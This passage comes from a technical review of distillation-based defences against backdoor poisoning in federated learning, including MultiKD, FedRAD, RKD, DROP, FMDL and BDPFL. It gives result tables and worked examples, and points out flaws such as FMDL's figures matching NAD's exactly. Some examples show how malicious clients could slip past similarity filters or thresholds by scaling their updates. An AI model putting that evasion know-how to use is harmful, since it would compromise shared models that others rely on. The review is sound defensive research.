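- UGBA generates triggers that adapt to the graph and are harder to notice.
- Opt-GDBA gives each malicious client its own optimised trigger.

By default, a malicious client poisoned half of its data, and the trigger had 30% as many nodes as an average graph. If a dataset's graphs average 40 nodes, the trigger has 12 nodes, a large share of the input compared with a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

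The table gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent and averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | MultiKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Subgraph | 24.09 / 67.11 | 4.30 / 70.15 |
| PROTEINS | UGBA | 73.88 / 62.27 | 0.12 / 72.14 |
| PROTEINS | Motif | 78.12 / 64.73 | 2.08 / 69.65 |
| PROTEINS | Opt-GDBA | 82.33 / 72.86 | 0.54 / 69.39 |
| NCI1 | Subgraph | 31.68 / 61.92 | 8.60 / 69.73 |
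| NCI1 | UGBA | 89.12 / 64.16 | 3.06 / 69.02 |
| NCI1 | Motif | 67.93 / 61.71 | 6.25 / 69.96 |
| NCI1 | Opt-GDBA | 80.06 / 70.42 | 0.11 / 69.39 |
| DD | Subgraph | 30.54 / 67.12 | 7.14 / 75.13 |
| DD | UGBA | 98.86 / 69.21 | 7.95 / 75.66 |
| DD | Motif | 64.63 / 64.97 | 7.78 / 76.19 |
| DD | Opt-GDBA | 78.53 / 71.34 | 6.84 / 75.14 |
| AIDS | Subgraph | 24.56 / 99.56 | 0.54 / 95.83 |
| AIDS | UGBA | 89.50 / 99.44 | 3.57 / 99.44 |
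| AIDS | Motif | 38.45 / 99.88 | 1.32 / 97.50 |
| AIDS | Opt-GDBA | 44.62 / 99.11 | 1.12 / 99.51 |

The average attack success rate across the 16 cases fell from 62.3% to 3.8%. The worst result, 8.60% on NCI1, is slightly above the 8% limit claimed in the abstract. Attack success also stayed low when Zhang and colleagues varied the trigger size or the share of poisoned data, and it fell substantially with two other kinds of graph network.

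Clean accuracy rose in 11 cases and never fell by more than 3.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues credit the rise to knowledge from the various honest clients. A simpler explanation is that the server trains the model on correctly labelled graphs in every round, which the undefended server does not do. Those graphs come from the test set, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded them when measuring accuracy. Including them would make only a small difference. A model that scored 70% on the other test graphs and 100% on these would score 71.5% overall.

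Some of the attack success rates are hard to interpret because the models make many ordinary mistakes. NCI1 has two classes, so any graph outside the attacker's target class that is misclassified ends up in the target class. Without a defence, the model under the Subgraph attack misclassified 38% of clean NCI1 graphs. If it made mistakes equally often in both classes, a trigger with no effect would have a success rate of about 38%. The measured success rate was 31.68%, so there may have been no working backdoor for MultiKD to remove.

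The lowest attack success rates raise a different problem. Under Opt-GDBA, MultiKD's model misclassified 30.6% of clean NCI1 graphs but put only 0.11% of triggered graphs in the target class. If the trigger has no effect and the classes are equally common, the model must misclassify about 61% of the graphs that belong to the target class and almost none of the others. Alternatively, the trigger may now push graphs away from the target class. Zhang and colleagues may also have counted only graphs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, in which case the Subgraph backdoor was real after all. They define the rate as the share of poisoned inputs that the model misclassifies as the target label, which does not settle which graphs they counted.

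This difficulty is mostly absent on AIDS because the models rarely make mistakes on its clean graphs. UGBA's success rate there fell from 89.50% to 3.57%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.44%. This is the clearest evidence in the table that MultiKD can suppress a working backdoor.

### What the ablation shows

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing the attention loss and the relation loss in turn to see how much each contributed. The table again gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

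| Dataset | Attention loss only | Relation loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 42.62 / 62.84 | 14.12 / 65.49 | 0.54 / 69.39 |
| NCI1 | 25.62 / 60.84 | 17.70 / 63.49 | 1.85 / 62.07 |
| DD | 34.57 / 67.22 | 15.26 / 63.14 | 6.84 / 75.14 |

Zhang and colleagues do not name the attack, but it was probably Opt-GDBA, because the results with both losses on PROTEINS and DD are identical to the Opt-GDBA results in the main experiments. The NCI1 result, however, matches none of the main results, and its clean accuracy is about seven percentage points lower than in any of them.

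Removing either of the two losses raises the attack success rate by 8 to 42 percentage points across the three datasets. The label loss presumably stayed in place in all of these tests. Zhang and colleagues say that the label loss is not enough to eliminate backdoors by itself, but they report no test of it alone.

That test is needed because the effect of fine-tuning varies too much between experiments for earlier results to replace it. In Li and colleagues' NAD experiments, fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.36%, far above NAD's. Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same kind of network, the same share of clean data and mostly the same attacks. Their fine-tuned models averaged 6.29% and NAD averaged 5.70%, so the attention loss added almost nothing. Their own method, which also matches relations between layers, reached 2.41%.

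Without a result for label training alone, the attention loss could even be harmful when used without the relation loss. For example, if label training alone had reduced attack success on PROTEINS to 30%, adding the attention loss would have raised it to 42.62%. This could happen if imitating the malicious teachers' maps helped preserve the backdoor. The relation loss did better without the attention loss than the reverse on all three datasets, despite containing so little information about each graph. That would be less surprising if label training accounted for much of the reduction in attack success.

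The ablation also does not show whether several teachers are better than one. The server could instead use a single fine-tuned teacher, as in NAD, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. None of the four defences they compared with MultiKD uses distillation.

### Can malicious teachers correct a backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the server does not need to filter the teachers because backdoored models generally behave normally on clean inputs, so their attention maps on those inputs should still contain useful knowledge about the task. But they also argue that triggers make poisoned models concentrate their attention abnormally, and that aligning the maps on clean inputs corrects this.

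These arguments conflict. If a malicious model's attention is abnormal only when the trigger is present, the abnormality never appears on the clean graphs, so the alignment loss has nothing to correct. If its attention is abnormal even on clean graphs, the loss has something to correct, but the malicious teachers then add their abnormal maps to the average that the student imitates.

Alignment can still help if the abnormal attention appears on clean graphs and most of the teachers are honest. In the earlier example, the honest teachers had the value 0.2 at one node, the malicious teacher had 1.7, and the average was 0.5. If the student starts at 0.9, training lowers its value towards 0.5, but not as far as the honest value of 0.2. With three malicious teachers out of five, the average would be 1.1, and training would raise the student's value. If the student starts at the average, the attention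 loss does not change its value at this node. This may not be rare, because the student's weights are the average of the teachers' weights.

The evidence from NAD also suggests that honest teachers do the most to weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues tried different teachers for a student already fine-tuned on clean data. A backdoored teacher lowered attack success only slightly, while a fine-tuned teacher lowered it drastically. An honest client resembles the fine-tuned teacher because it starts from the global model and trains on its own clean data, whereas a malicious client resembles the backdoored teacher.

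To explain MultiKD's results when malicious clients poison more of their data, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that heavily poisoned models become more inconsistent in their attention, which makes it easier for distillation to identify and suppress malicious patterns. But the loss does not identify malicious teachers or reduce their weight, so a more abnormal attention map would shift the average further from the honest clients' maps.

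MultiKD may work partly because the server runs it in every round, which gives a backdoor little time to build up. If the defence succeeds in one round, the honest clients start the next from a mostly clean model, and the server only has to remove what the malicious clients have just added. NAD's task is harder because its student starts with a fully trained backdoor. Training on labels in every round might provide some of the same benefit without any teachers.

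All of this depends on how many of the teachers are malicious, which Zhang and colleagues never report. They write only that "a portion of participants" are adversaries and that they used each attack's recommended settings. With one malicious client among the ten, half of all rounds would have no malicious teacher. With four, only 2.4% of rounds would have none, and malicious teachers would be the majority in 26%. It is therefore unclear how demanding the reported tests were.

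### When every teacher has a backdoor

*Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) tests a case with no honest teachers, outside federated learning. A user obtains seven image classifiers from different suppliers, each with its own trigger but all with the same target class. The user averages their logits and trains a new network on a small clean dataset to match both this average and the true labels. A smaller network then learns from that network and the labels. On MNIST, both networks had an attack success rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.6% for a majority vote of the seven classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the intermediate network reached 2.6%, but the final one rose to 5.4%, slightly worse than the majority vote's 5.1%. The final network's clean accuracy was 66.8%, against 83.1% for the vote, though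 it had about a twentieth of the parameters of the original seven. Heydari and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the small clean dataset and the greater difficulty of CIFAR-10. Both networks were new, so neither had an existing backdoor to remove, which makes the problem easier than MultiKD's. They did not train a network on the clean labels alone, so how much the seven teachers contributed is unknown.

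## How can poisoned teachers be filtered out or outvoted?

MultiKD gives each malicious client the same weight in the average as an honest one. Other defences try to reduce that weight, either by combining the teachers' predictions in a way that limits the effect of outliers or by removing suspicious client models before distillation.

### Mean and median

Suppose a server shows five teachers an image of a stop sign with a yellow square on it. Three teachers come from honest clients, and two come from malicious clients and have a backdoor that makes them label such signs as speed limits. The table gives the teachers' logits for both classes and two ways of combining them.

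| Class | Each honest teacher | Each poisoned teacher | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (true class) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Speed limit (target class) | 0 | 12 | 4.8 | 0 |

A student trained on the mean of the teachers' logits learns to classify the sign as a speed limit with a probability of 0.86, while one trained on the median learns to classify it as a stop sign with a probability of 0.99. The poisoned minority outweighs the honest majority in the mean because logits have no upper limit. Even one poisoned teacher among five could do this by giving the target class a logit above 20.

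The server can also turn each teacher's logits into probabilities before averaging them, which limits each teacher to a fifth of the total. "Stop" then wins by 0.60 to 0.40, but only because the honest teachers are confident. If each honest teacher gave "stop" a probability of only 0.8, the average would be 0.48 and the target class would win, while the median would still select "stop". With three poisoned teachers out of five, all of these rules select the target class.

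The choice between the mean and the median of the teachers' outputs matters much less when the reference data contain no triggers, because the two are then almost equal. Neither rule changes the student's starting weights, which may already contain the backdoor.

### FedDF, FedBE and FedRAD

FedDF uses the mean. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, designed it to merge client models that differ in their training data or architecture. For each reference input $x$, the student learns to match

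$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\right)$$

where $f_i(x)$ are the logits of client model $i$. The word "robust" in the title refers to differences between clients, and Lin and colleagues tested no attacks. For one network they did add a filter, which drops client models that do no better than guessing on the server's validation data. A backdoored model would pass because it classifies clean inputs well. A footnote suggests that the server could defend against attacks by adapting Krum or Bulyan, two aggregation rules that exclude outliers.

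Lin and colleagues found that starting the student from the average of the client models is important for the distilled model's quality. A defender who uses a new student to avoid inheriting a backdoor may therefore lose accuracy.

Chen and Chao's *FedBE* (2020) adds more teachers by fitting a Gaussian or Dirichlet distribution to the client models and sampling new models from it. According to the survey *Bayesian Federated Learning* (2023), the sampled models together label unlabelled data, and the server distils the global model on those labels.

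Sampling does not remove an attacker's influence, because the attacker's weights help determine the distribution. In the earlier example of model replacement, nine honest clients sent 0.50 for one weight and the attacker sent 3.50. A Gaussian fitted to these ten values has a mean of 0.80, which is the value the attacker wanted, and a standard deviation of 0.90.

*FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) replaces the mean of the clients' logits with the median. The server runs every client model on unlabelled reference data and counts how often each client gives the median logit, across all images and classes. Each client's share of the total count, adjusted for the size of its dataset, becomes its weight when the server averages the client models. The server then trains the averaged model, the student, to match the median logits.

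Sturluson and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 30 clients, ten of which were harmful. In one test, the ten clients added strong random noise to their weights. In another, they trained with every label set to 0. The table gives the percentage error rate after 30 rounds, with data spread evenly across clients.

| Method | No attack | Ten noisy clients | Ten mislabelling clients |
|---|---|---|---|
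| FedAvg | 5.24 | 90.03 | 17.33 |
| FedDF (mean logits) | 5.43 | 90.06 | 65.20 |
| FedBE (mean probabilities) | 5.36 | 90.24 | 30.40 |
| FedDF with median logits | 5.45 | 81.02 | 8.34 |
| FedRAD | 5.29 | 5.44 | 5.89 |

When some clients mislabelled their data, FedDF, which distils from mean logits, had almost four times the error rate of FedAvg, although FedDF's error rate varied widely between runs. FedBE did better than FedDF, perhaps because averaging probabilities limits each teacher's influence, but its sampled teachers may also have helped. Switching FedDF to median logits cut its error rate from 65.20% to 8.34%.

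The student's starting weights matter when some clients are noisy. Median logits alone left an error rate of 81.02% because the student still started from an average distorted by noise. FedRAD gave the noisy clients scores close to zero, so their weights barely affected the average, and the error rate was almost as low as without an attack.

Neither attack was a backdoor with a trigger. A client that labels everything as 0 makes mistakes on ordinary digits, and these show up on the reference data. A backdoored model makes no such mistakes, so it should give the median logit about as often as an honest model and get a normal weight in the average. Its weight could even be higher than normal, because FedRAD sets no upper limit on a client's score and gives higher scores to models whose outputs are close to the middle.

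### Filtering before distillation

Alharbi and colleagues criticise FedBE and FedRAD, as well as FedDF, for not excluding compromised models. Their method, Robust Knowledge Distillation (RKD), filters the client models twice before distilling them.

The server begins by computing the cosine similarity between each client's weights $\theta_i$ and the current global weights $w$:

$$s_i = \frac{\theta_i \cdot w}{\|\theta_i\|\,\|w\|}$$

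This reduces each model to a single number. The server then runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups nearby values and treats isolated ones as noise. HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. The server treats the cluster with the highest average similarity as benign and rejects all other models.

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently (3, 4). An honest client with typical data returns (3.1, 4.1), an honest client with unusual data returns (4, 4), and a malicious client returns (3.2, 3.9). Their cosine similarities to the current weights are 1.000, 0.990 and 0.999. The malicious client looks more trustworthy than the honest one with unusual data because it changed the direction of the weights less. If it multiplied its weights by ten and sent (32, 39), its similarity would still be 0.999.

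The rule for choosing the benign cluster also ignores the number of clients in it. A few malicious clients that make small, similar changes could form a cluster with a higher average similarity than a much larger group of honest clients. The server would then keep the malicious models and reject the honest ones.

Next, the server takes the median of each weight across the benign cluster and measures how far each model is from this median model. It keeps models whose distance is below a threshold. This step would catch the client that sent (32, 39), provided most of the cluster is honest. As an example of a threshold, Alharbi and colleagues give

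$$\epsilon = \mu_d + k\,\sigma_d$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances and $k$ controls how strict the filter is. Malicious models raise both $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$, which makes the threshold more lenient. No more than a share $1/(1+k^2)$ of the models can ever exceed it. With $k = 2$, that is one fifth. If five of the 20 models in the cluster were malicious and equally far from the median model, while the honest models were all close to it, the server would keep all five, however far away they were.

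The server averages the selected models to create the student. It then distils them into the student on unlabelled reference data, using the softmax of their mean logits as the target. A poisoned model that passes both filters can therefore shift the target in the same way as in FedDF.

The new global model is a running average of the student's weights during distillation, a technique called stochastic weight averaging. Alharbi and colleagues use it to stabilise training and improve generalisation. After four updates, the student's starting weights still make up a fifth of the average. If those starting weights contain a backdoor, averaging preserves some of it even when distillation has started to remove it.

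RKD also controls who receives the new global model. A rejected client has to continue from its own local model until the server classifies it as benign again. Alharbi and colleagues say this prevents attackers from adapting to the latest global model, but it also reveals to attackers that the server has caught them. In an alternative version, the server sends rejected clients the global model with added noise of total length about 0.0001, so they still receive a nearly exact copy. This may hide the rejection, but it can hardly keep them from adapting.

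### Which part of RKD provides the security?

Alharbi and colleagues report attack success rates below 17% with accuracy above 80%. They tested three reduced versions of RKD to see what each part contributes. With 20% and 40% malicious clients, they used a distributed attack in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger. With 60%, they switched to F3BA, which flips the signs of a few important weights. The results at 60% may therefore differ because of the new attack as well as the larger number of attackers.

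Without either filter, RKD is close to FedDF with weight averaging. This version worked reasonably well against 20% malicious clients, but its protection dropped sharply at 40% and failed at 60%. With clustering but no selection near the median, RKD handled 20%, did noticeably worse at 40% and had a higher attack success rate at 60%. With both filters but no distillation, it kept attack success low, but its accuracy was about 20% below that of the full method.

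In these tests, the security comes from the filters rather than from distillation, which provides accuracy. This fits the linear example, in which clean reference data could not remove a backdoor that was already in the student. RKD's student starts as an average of client models, so the best protection is to keep poisoned models out of that average.

Changing a network's normalisation may recover some of the accuracy that distillation restores. Many image networks use batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics from the training data. Averaging such networks works badly when clients have different data. With very uneven CIFAR-10 data, Lin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.2% for FedAvg and 71.4% for FedDF. Giving FedAvg's network another kind of normalisation raised its accuracy to 68.4%, two thirds of the way to FedDF's. RKD's CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18,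 normally uses batch normalisation, so the same change might recover part of its lost accuracy without distillation.

### The minimum cluster size

The clustering step depends on the minimum cluster size $Q$, which RKD lowers as training proceeds. With $N$ clients, the value in round $r$ is

$$Q = \max(2, \lceil 0.2N - r \rceil)$$

Alharbi and colleagues compared this formula with fixed $Q$ values of 2 and 20 on CIFAR-10. Twelve of the 30 clients used A3FL, an attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the global model. The attack succeeded more often with either fixed value than with the formula. The researchers explain that when $Q$ is 2, very small clusters allow malicious updates to dominate, while setting $Q$ to 20 excludes many honest clients and misclassifies some malicious ones.

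The result for 20 follows because only 18 of the clients were honest, so any cluster of 20 had to include at least two malicious ones.

The result for 2 is much harder to explain. With 30 clients, the formula gives 6, 5, 4 and 3 in rounds 0 to 3, then 2 in every later round, the same value that left attack success high when it was fixed. Either the first four rounds decide the outcome for the rest of training, or the experiment used a different rule from the published one.

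The early rounds could have a lasting effect because rejected clients do not receive the new global model. They keep training their own models, which may drift away from the global one. If they do, their similarity falls and the server rejects them again. If the larger clusters in the first four rounds lead the server to reject the attackers, it could keep rejecting them after $Q$ drops to 2. It could also keep rejecting honest clients that it first rejected by mistake.

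The version with noise casts doubt on this explanation. In that version, rejected clients receive almost the same model as everyone else, so they do not drift away, yet Alharbi and colleagues report that it also reduces the risk from adaptive attacks. The reason for RKD's success in this experiment will remain unclear until someone tests the formula with and without the lock-out.

### DROP

RKD's malicious clients poisoned half of their data, which probably made their models easier to tell apart from honest ones. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who poison as little as 1.25% of their data. At that rate, if 50 clients share the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images equally, each malicious client alters only about 12 of its 1,000 images. The backdoor is also narrower than usual because it affects a single victim class. For example, a small patch makes the model classify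 planes as horses but is not meant to affect other classes.

DROP combines clustering, a record of each client's behaviour, and distillation. The server starts with every client's model as its own cluster and keeps merging clusters until two remain. At each step it merges the pair $A$ and $B$ with the lowest cost

$$d(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|_2^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of models in cluster $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their average. For two single models at a distance of 1, the cost is 0.5. For two clusters of ten models whose averages are equally far apart, it is 5. The server therefore tends to leave large, separate groups unmerged until the end. It treats the smaller of the two remaining clusters as suspicious.

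This rule always flags at least one client, even when every client is honest. It also flags the wrong group when malicious clients are in the majority. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random each round, the malicious clients outnumber the honest ones in about 10% of rounds and equal them in another 12%.

DROP therefore keeps a penalty score for each client. The score starts at zero, rises by $p$ when the clustering flags the client and falls by $r$ when it does not, but never below zero. Only clients with a score of zero contribute to the global model, and the server can permanently ban clients with very high scores. Suppose $p = 3$ and $r = 1$. A client that the server flags once must pass three rounds before it can contribute again. An honest client's score drifts upwards if the server flags it in more than a quarter of its rounds, so unusual data could exclude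 it for good.

In DROP, the server averages the remaining models and distils them into a "clone" network, which becomes the new global model. It generates synthetic images and trains the clone on them to minimise the absolute difference between the clone's logits and the mean logits of the accepted client models. If DROP instead summed the absolute differences from each teacher, the best value for each logit would be the median of the teachers' values, and a minority of poisoned teachers could no longer shift it arbitrarily far.

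Distillation takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy, so the server runs it only every fifth round on CIFAR-10. Syros and colleagues also tested DROPlet, a version with clustering and penalties but no distillation, and comparing it with the full version shows what distillation adds.

### Where the filters fail

In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. CINIC-10 is a larger and harder dataset related to CIFAR-10, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The table gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

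| Dataset | Poisoned data | No defence | DROPlet | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.25% | 85.5 / 87.6 | 91.3 / 87.5 | 1.3 / 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 96.6 / 87.3 | 0.1 / 87.1 | 1.1 / 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 98.4 / 87.4 | 0.9 / 87.2 | 0.5 / 75.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 1.25% | 94.6 / 74.6 | 16.0 / 74.1 | 1.2 / 65.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 2.5% | 98.7 / 74.5 | 0.5 / 74.3 | 1.4 / 65.7 |
| EMNIST | 1.25% | 98.5 / 89.2 | 1.5 / 89.0 | 0.8 / 88.6 |
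| EMNIST | 2.5% | 97.8 / 89.1 | 1.0 / 89.0 | 1.0 / 89.1 |

When malicious clients poison 2.5% or more of their data, the filters are enough, and distillation lowers accuracy without adding security. When they poison only 1.25% on CIFAR-10, the filters do not help at all, but distillation lowers the attack success rate from 91.3% to 1.3%.

The change between 1.25% and 2.5% is abrupt, and where it occurs depends on the attack. Chameleon, which makes poisoned images resemble ordinary ones in the network's internal features, still succeeded 99.9% of the time against DROPlet on CIFAR-10 when clients poisoned 2.5% of their data. DROP reduced this to 1.2%. Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, succeeded 97.0% of the time against DROPlet on CINIC-10 when clients poisoned 1.25% of their data, compared with 1.2% of the time against DROP.

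RKD's ablation suggested the opposite, that security came from the filters. The amount of poisoned data explains some of the difference, since RKD's attackers poisoned a share 40 times as large as the quietest attackers did here. RKD's filters therefore remain untested against such quiet attackers.

The student's starting weights may also matter. DROP adapts a model-stealing technique, in which an outsider copies a model by training another network on the model's outputs. If the clone starts from new weights, then unlike RKD's student, it has no existing backdoor to remove. That would explain both the strong protection and the loss of accuracy.

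The loss of accuracy depends on how the clients train. Syros and colleagues tried ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, all of which let the attack succeed on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. DROP reduced the attack success rate to 1.93% on average and 5.5% at most. The defended model's accuracy ranged from 62.6% to 80.5%, between 7 and 20 percentage points below the undefended model's. Syros and colleagues argue that better distillation methods could reduce this loss.

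DROP's protection on CIFAR-10 disappeared when clients had different mixes of classes. With 1.25% poisoned data, the attack success rate was 88.7% at $\alpha = 1$, 93.0% at $\alpha = 10$ and 80.6% at $\alpha = 100$. Classes are spread almost evenly at $\alpha = 100$, but the rate was still far above the 1.3% that DROP achieved with an even split. On EMNIST, the rate never exceeded 16.5%.

Syros and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's varied images make it hard to tell honest updates from malicious ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the filters had also failed on the evenly split data, where distillation made up for the failure. Something must also have weakened the distillation or allowed the backdoor to return afterwards. The backdoor may build up again during the four rounds between distillations. Measuring attack success immediately before and after each distillation would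 show whether this happens.

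## How does mutual distillation between two models on one client work?

MultiKD, RKD and DROP run on the server, which needs access to each client's individual model. Mutual distillation runs on the clients instead. Each client keeps a private model that never leaves the device and a copy of the global model, which it trains and sends back as usual. The client trains the two models together on its own data, each to imitate the other. The server only averages what it receives, so it can use secure aggregation.

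### One round

At the start of a round, the server sends the current global model to the selected clients. An honest client overwrites its old copy of the global model and leaves its private model unchanged. For each small batch of data, the client trains both models to match the true labels and each other's predictions, as in deep mutual learning. After several passes through its data, it sends the trained copy to the server and keeps the private model for the next round. The server averages the copies into a new global model. Private models never enter the average, so their architecture can differ from the global model's.

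A malicious client can skip mutual distillation and do without a private model. It can train its copy of the shared model on poisoned data, scale up the update and send it, as it would against an undefended server. The server cannot check whether a client followed the procedure, so nothing weakens a malicious update before it enters the average. Honest clients can only try to remove the backdoor from their own copies in the next round.

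### Private and global protection

In the linear sign classifier from earlier, the backdoor works when $w_2$, the weight on the yellow square, is above 2. Suppose the global model has $w_2 = 5$, while an honest client's private model has trained only on clean signs and has $w_2 = 0$. Training on clean signs leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so the private model stays clean and the client's copy of the global model keeps its backdoor. The two models can classify every clean sign the same way and still classify a stop sign with a yellow square differently.

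In a deep network, training beside a clean private model may weaken the copy's backdoor, because the trigger and the ordinary features share neurons. The global model is still harder to protect. Suppose ten clients take part in every round, three of them malicious. Each honest client halves $w_2$ during local training, and each malicious client sends back 5. After one round, the average is

$$0.7 \times 2.5 + 0.3 \times 5 = 3.25$$

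Over many rounds, the global model's $w_2$ settles at about 2.31, so its backdoor still works. After local training, an honest client's copy has a $w_2$ of about 1.15 and classifies the stop sign correctly.

If the honest clients removed $w_2$ completely, the average would be 1.5 and the backdoor would fail. But the malicious clients could respond by scaling up their updates. If each sent 16.7, the global value would return to 5.

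An attack success rate for a client-side defence therefore means little unless we know which model was tested. A hospital that uses its own private model can be safe even when the global model has a backdoor, but a company that downloads the final global model does not get that protection.

### FMDL

FMDL, short for federated mutual distillation learning, has two aims: to give each client a model suited to its own data and to remove backdoors. The client minimises one loss for each model:

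$$L_{\text{private}} = \alpha L_C^{\text{private}} + (1-\alpha)\, D_{KL}(p_{\text{local}} \,\|\, p_{\text{private}})$$

$$L_{\text{local}} = \beta L_C^{\text{local}} + (1-\beta)\, D_{KL}(p_{\text{private}} \,\|\, p_{\text{local}})$$

"Local" refers to the client's copy of the global model, and $L_C$ is the classification loss on the true labels. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each model learns from the labels and how much from the other model.

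To remove triggers, FMDL adds the attention loss from neural attention distillation (NAD) to $L_{\text{local}}$, with the private model as the teacher. The copy therefore imitates the private model's attention maps as well as its predictions. The published losses have no attention term for the private model, so it imitates only the copy's predictions.

The method also fine-tunes a clean teacher on a small clean subset of the data, but this teacher's role is unclear. *FMDL* describes the copy and the private model as two students, and its losses contain no other model. If the fine-tuned teacher is the private model, the defence amounts to NAD with an added exchange of predictions.

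The choice of $\beta$ is also puzzling. The paper sets it to 0.5, citing the NAD experiments and arguing that a larger $\beta$ gives a stronger defence. In NAD, $\beta$ multiplies the attention loss, and Li and colleagues used values of 10,000 and 20,000 in one set of tests. In FMDL, the attention loss has a fixed weight of 1 and $\beta$ multiplies the label loss, so raising $\beta$ makes the copy imitate the private model's predictions less.

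### Were FMDL's backdoor tests federated?

*FMDL* reports results against six attacks, including BadNets and Blend, described earlier. The Trojan attack computes its trigger from the network. The clean-label attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. SIG adds faint stripes to an image, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass. The table lists *FMDL*'s attack success rates, in per cent, beside those that Li and colleagues published for NAD in 2021.

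| Attack | FMDL paper, before | FMDL paper, after | NAD paper, before | NAD paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.77 | 100 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 100 | 19.63 | 100 | 19.63 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 4.04 | 99.97 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 9.18 | 99.21 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 2.52 | 99.91 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 3.18 | 95.16 | 3.18 |

All twelve pairs are identical. The average change in clean accuracy (2.66%), the results for four attention-map formulas, and the results of a test with very little clean data are also the same. In total, more than 20 figures match to the last digit.

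The two papers describe quite different experiments. Li and colleagues repaired a single wide residual network and ran Refool on traffic signs. *FMDL* lists only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as its data, and describes a multilayer perceptron and a small convolutional network. New tests on these networks would not reproduce so many of the earlier results exactly, so the backdoor figures in *FMDL* almost certainly come from Li and colleagues' single-model experiment. *FMDL* specifies no malicious clients or training rounds for the backdoor tests. It describes how an attacker would use green cars, striped cars and a watermark as triggers, but gives no results for them.

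The comparisons would show little about federated learning in any case, because the three baselines all repair a finished model and the paper does not compare FMDL with any aggregation-based defence. The baselines are fine-tuning, fine-pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little on clean data before fine-tuning, and mode connectivity repair, which trains a path of models between two sets of weights and selects one of them.

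In tests without attackers, which did involve several clients, FMDL was more accurate than FedAvg and converged faster. In a run with five clients, their personalised models were also more accurate than models the clients trained alone. This suggests that clients gain accuracy from the exchange, but there is no evidence from a federated setting that FMDL removes backdoors.

### BDPFL

*BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests mutual distillation against attacks on a federation. Its defence is for personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with its own model instead of a shared one. It uses the same arrangement of a copy and a private model, but the two also imitate each other layer by layer.

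The layers do not all count equally. Zhu and colleagues argue that triggers are more likely to pass through the deeper layers, so they give layer $l$ the weight

$$\beta_l = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma l}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the first four layers have weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. The argument assumes that early layers extract broad features and deeper ones extract fine details. But image networks usually detect edges and small patterns in the early layers and broader features in the deeper ones, so a small patch might already affect the early layers.

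The two models are compared through explanation heatmaps, which Zhu and colleagues compute with a method called Grad-CAM. An attention map treats all channels alike, whereas a heatmap weights each channel by its effect on the score of a chosen class $c$. The weight of channel $k$ is the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in the channel, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero:

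$$a_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad H^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k a_k^c A^k\right)$$

The earlier layer had two channels with activations (1, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 1), which gave the attention map (1, 5, 9, 2). If the first channel raises the class score with a weight of 0.5 and the second lowers it with a weight of −0.2, the weighted sum is (0.5, 0.8, −0.6, 0.3) and the heatmap is (0.5, 0.8, 0, 0.3). The third position has the highest value in the attention map but is zero in the heatmap, because the only channel active there lowers the class score.

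A backdoored model's heatmap may concentrate on the trigger, while a clean model's heatmap highlights useful parts of the object. Matching the heatmaps is meant to correct this difference. However, a channel that clean images never activate adds nothing to the heatmap, so neither matching heatmaps nor matching attention maps can correct it.

Zhu and colleagues put the pieces together in two losses:

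$$L_{\text{copy}} = L_{\text{mut}}^{\text{copy}} + \sum_l \beta_l \left\| H^l_{\text{copy}} - H^l_{\text{private}} \right\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{private}} = L_{\text{mut}}^{\text{private}} + \sum_l \left\| H^l_{\text{private}} - H^l_{\text{copy}} \right\|^2$$

The terms $L_{\text{mut}}$ contain the label loss and the exchange of predictions. The paper explains the weights $\beta_l$ as limiting what passes from the global model to the private one, but in the formulas they limit what passes from the private model to the copy of the global model. Under these formulas, the private model imitates a possibly backdoored copy at full strength in every layer, while the copy receives only a weakened correction.

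### BDPFL's results

The federation had 100 clients with unevenly distributed classes ($\alpha = 0.5$). In each of 1,000 rounds, ten clients took part and made 20 passes through their data. The three malicious clients took part in every round, so they made up 3% of all clients but 30% of those whose models were averaged.

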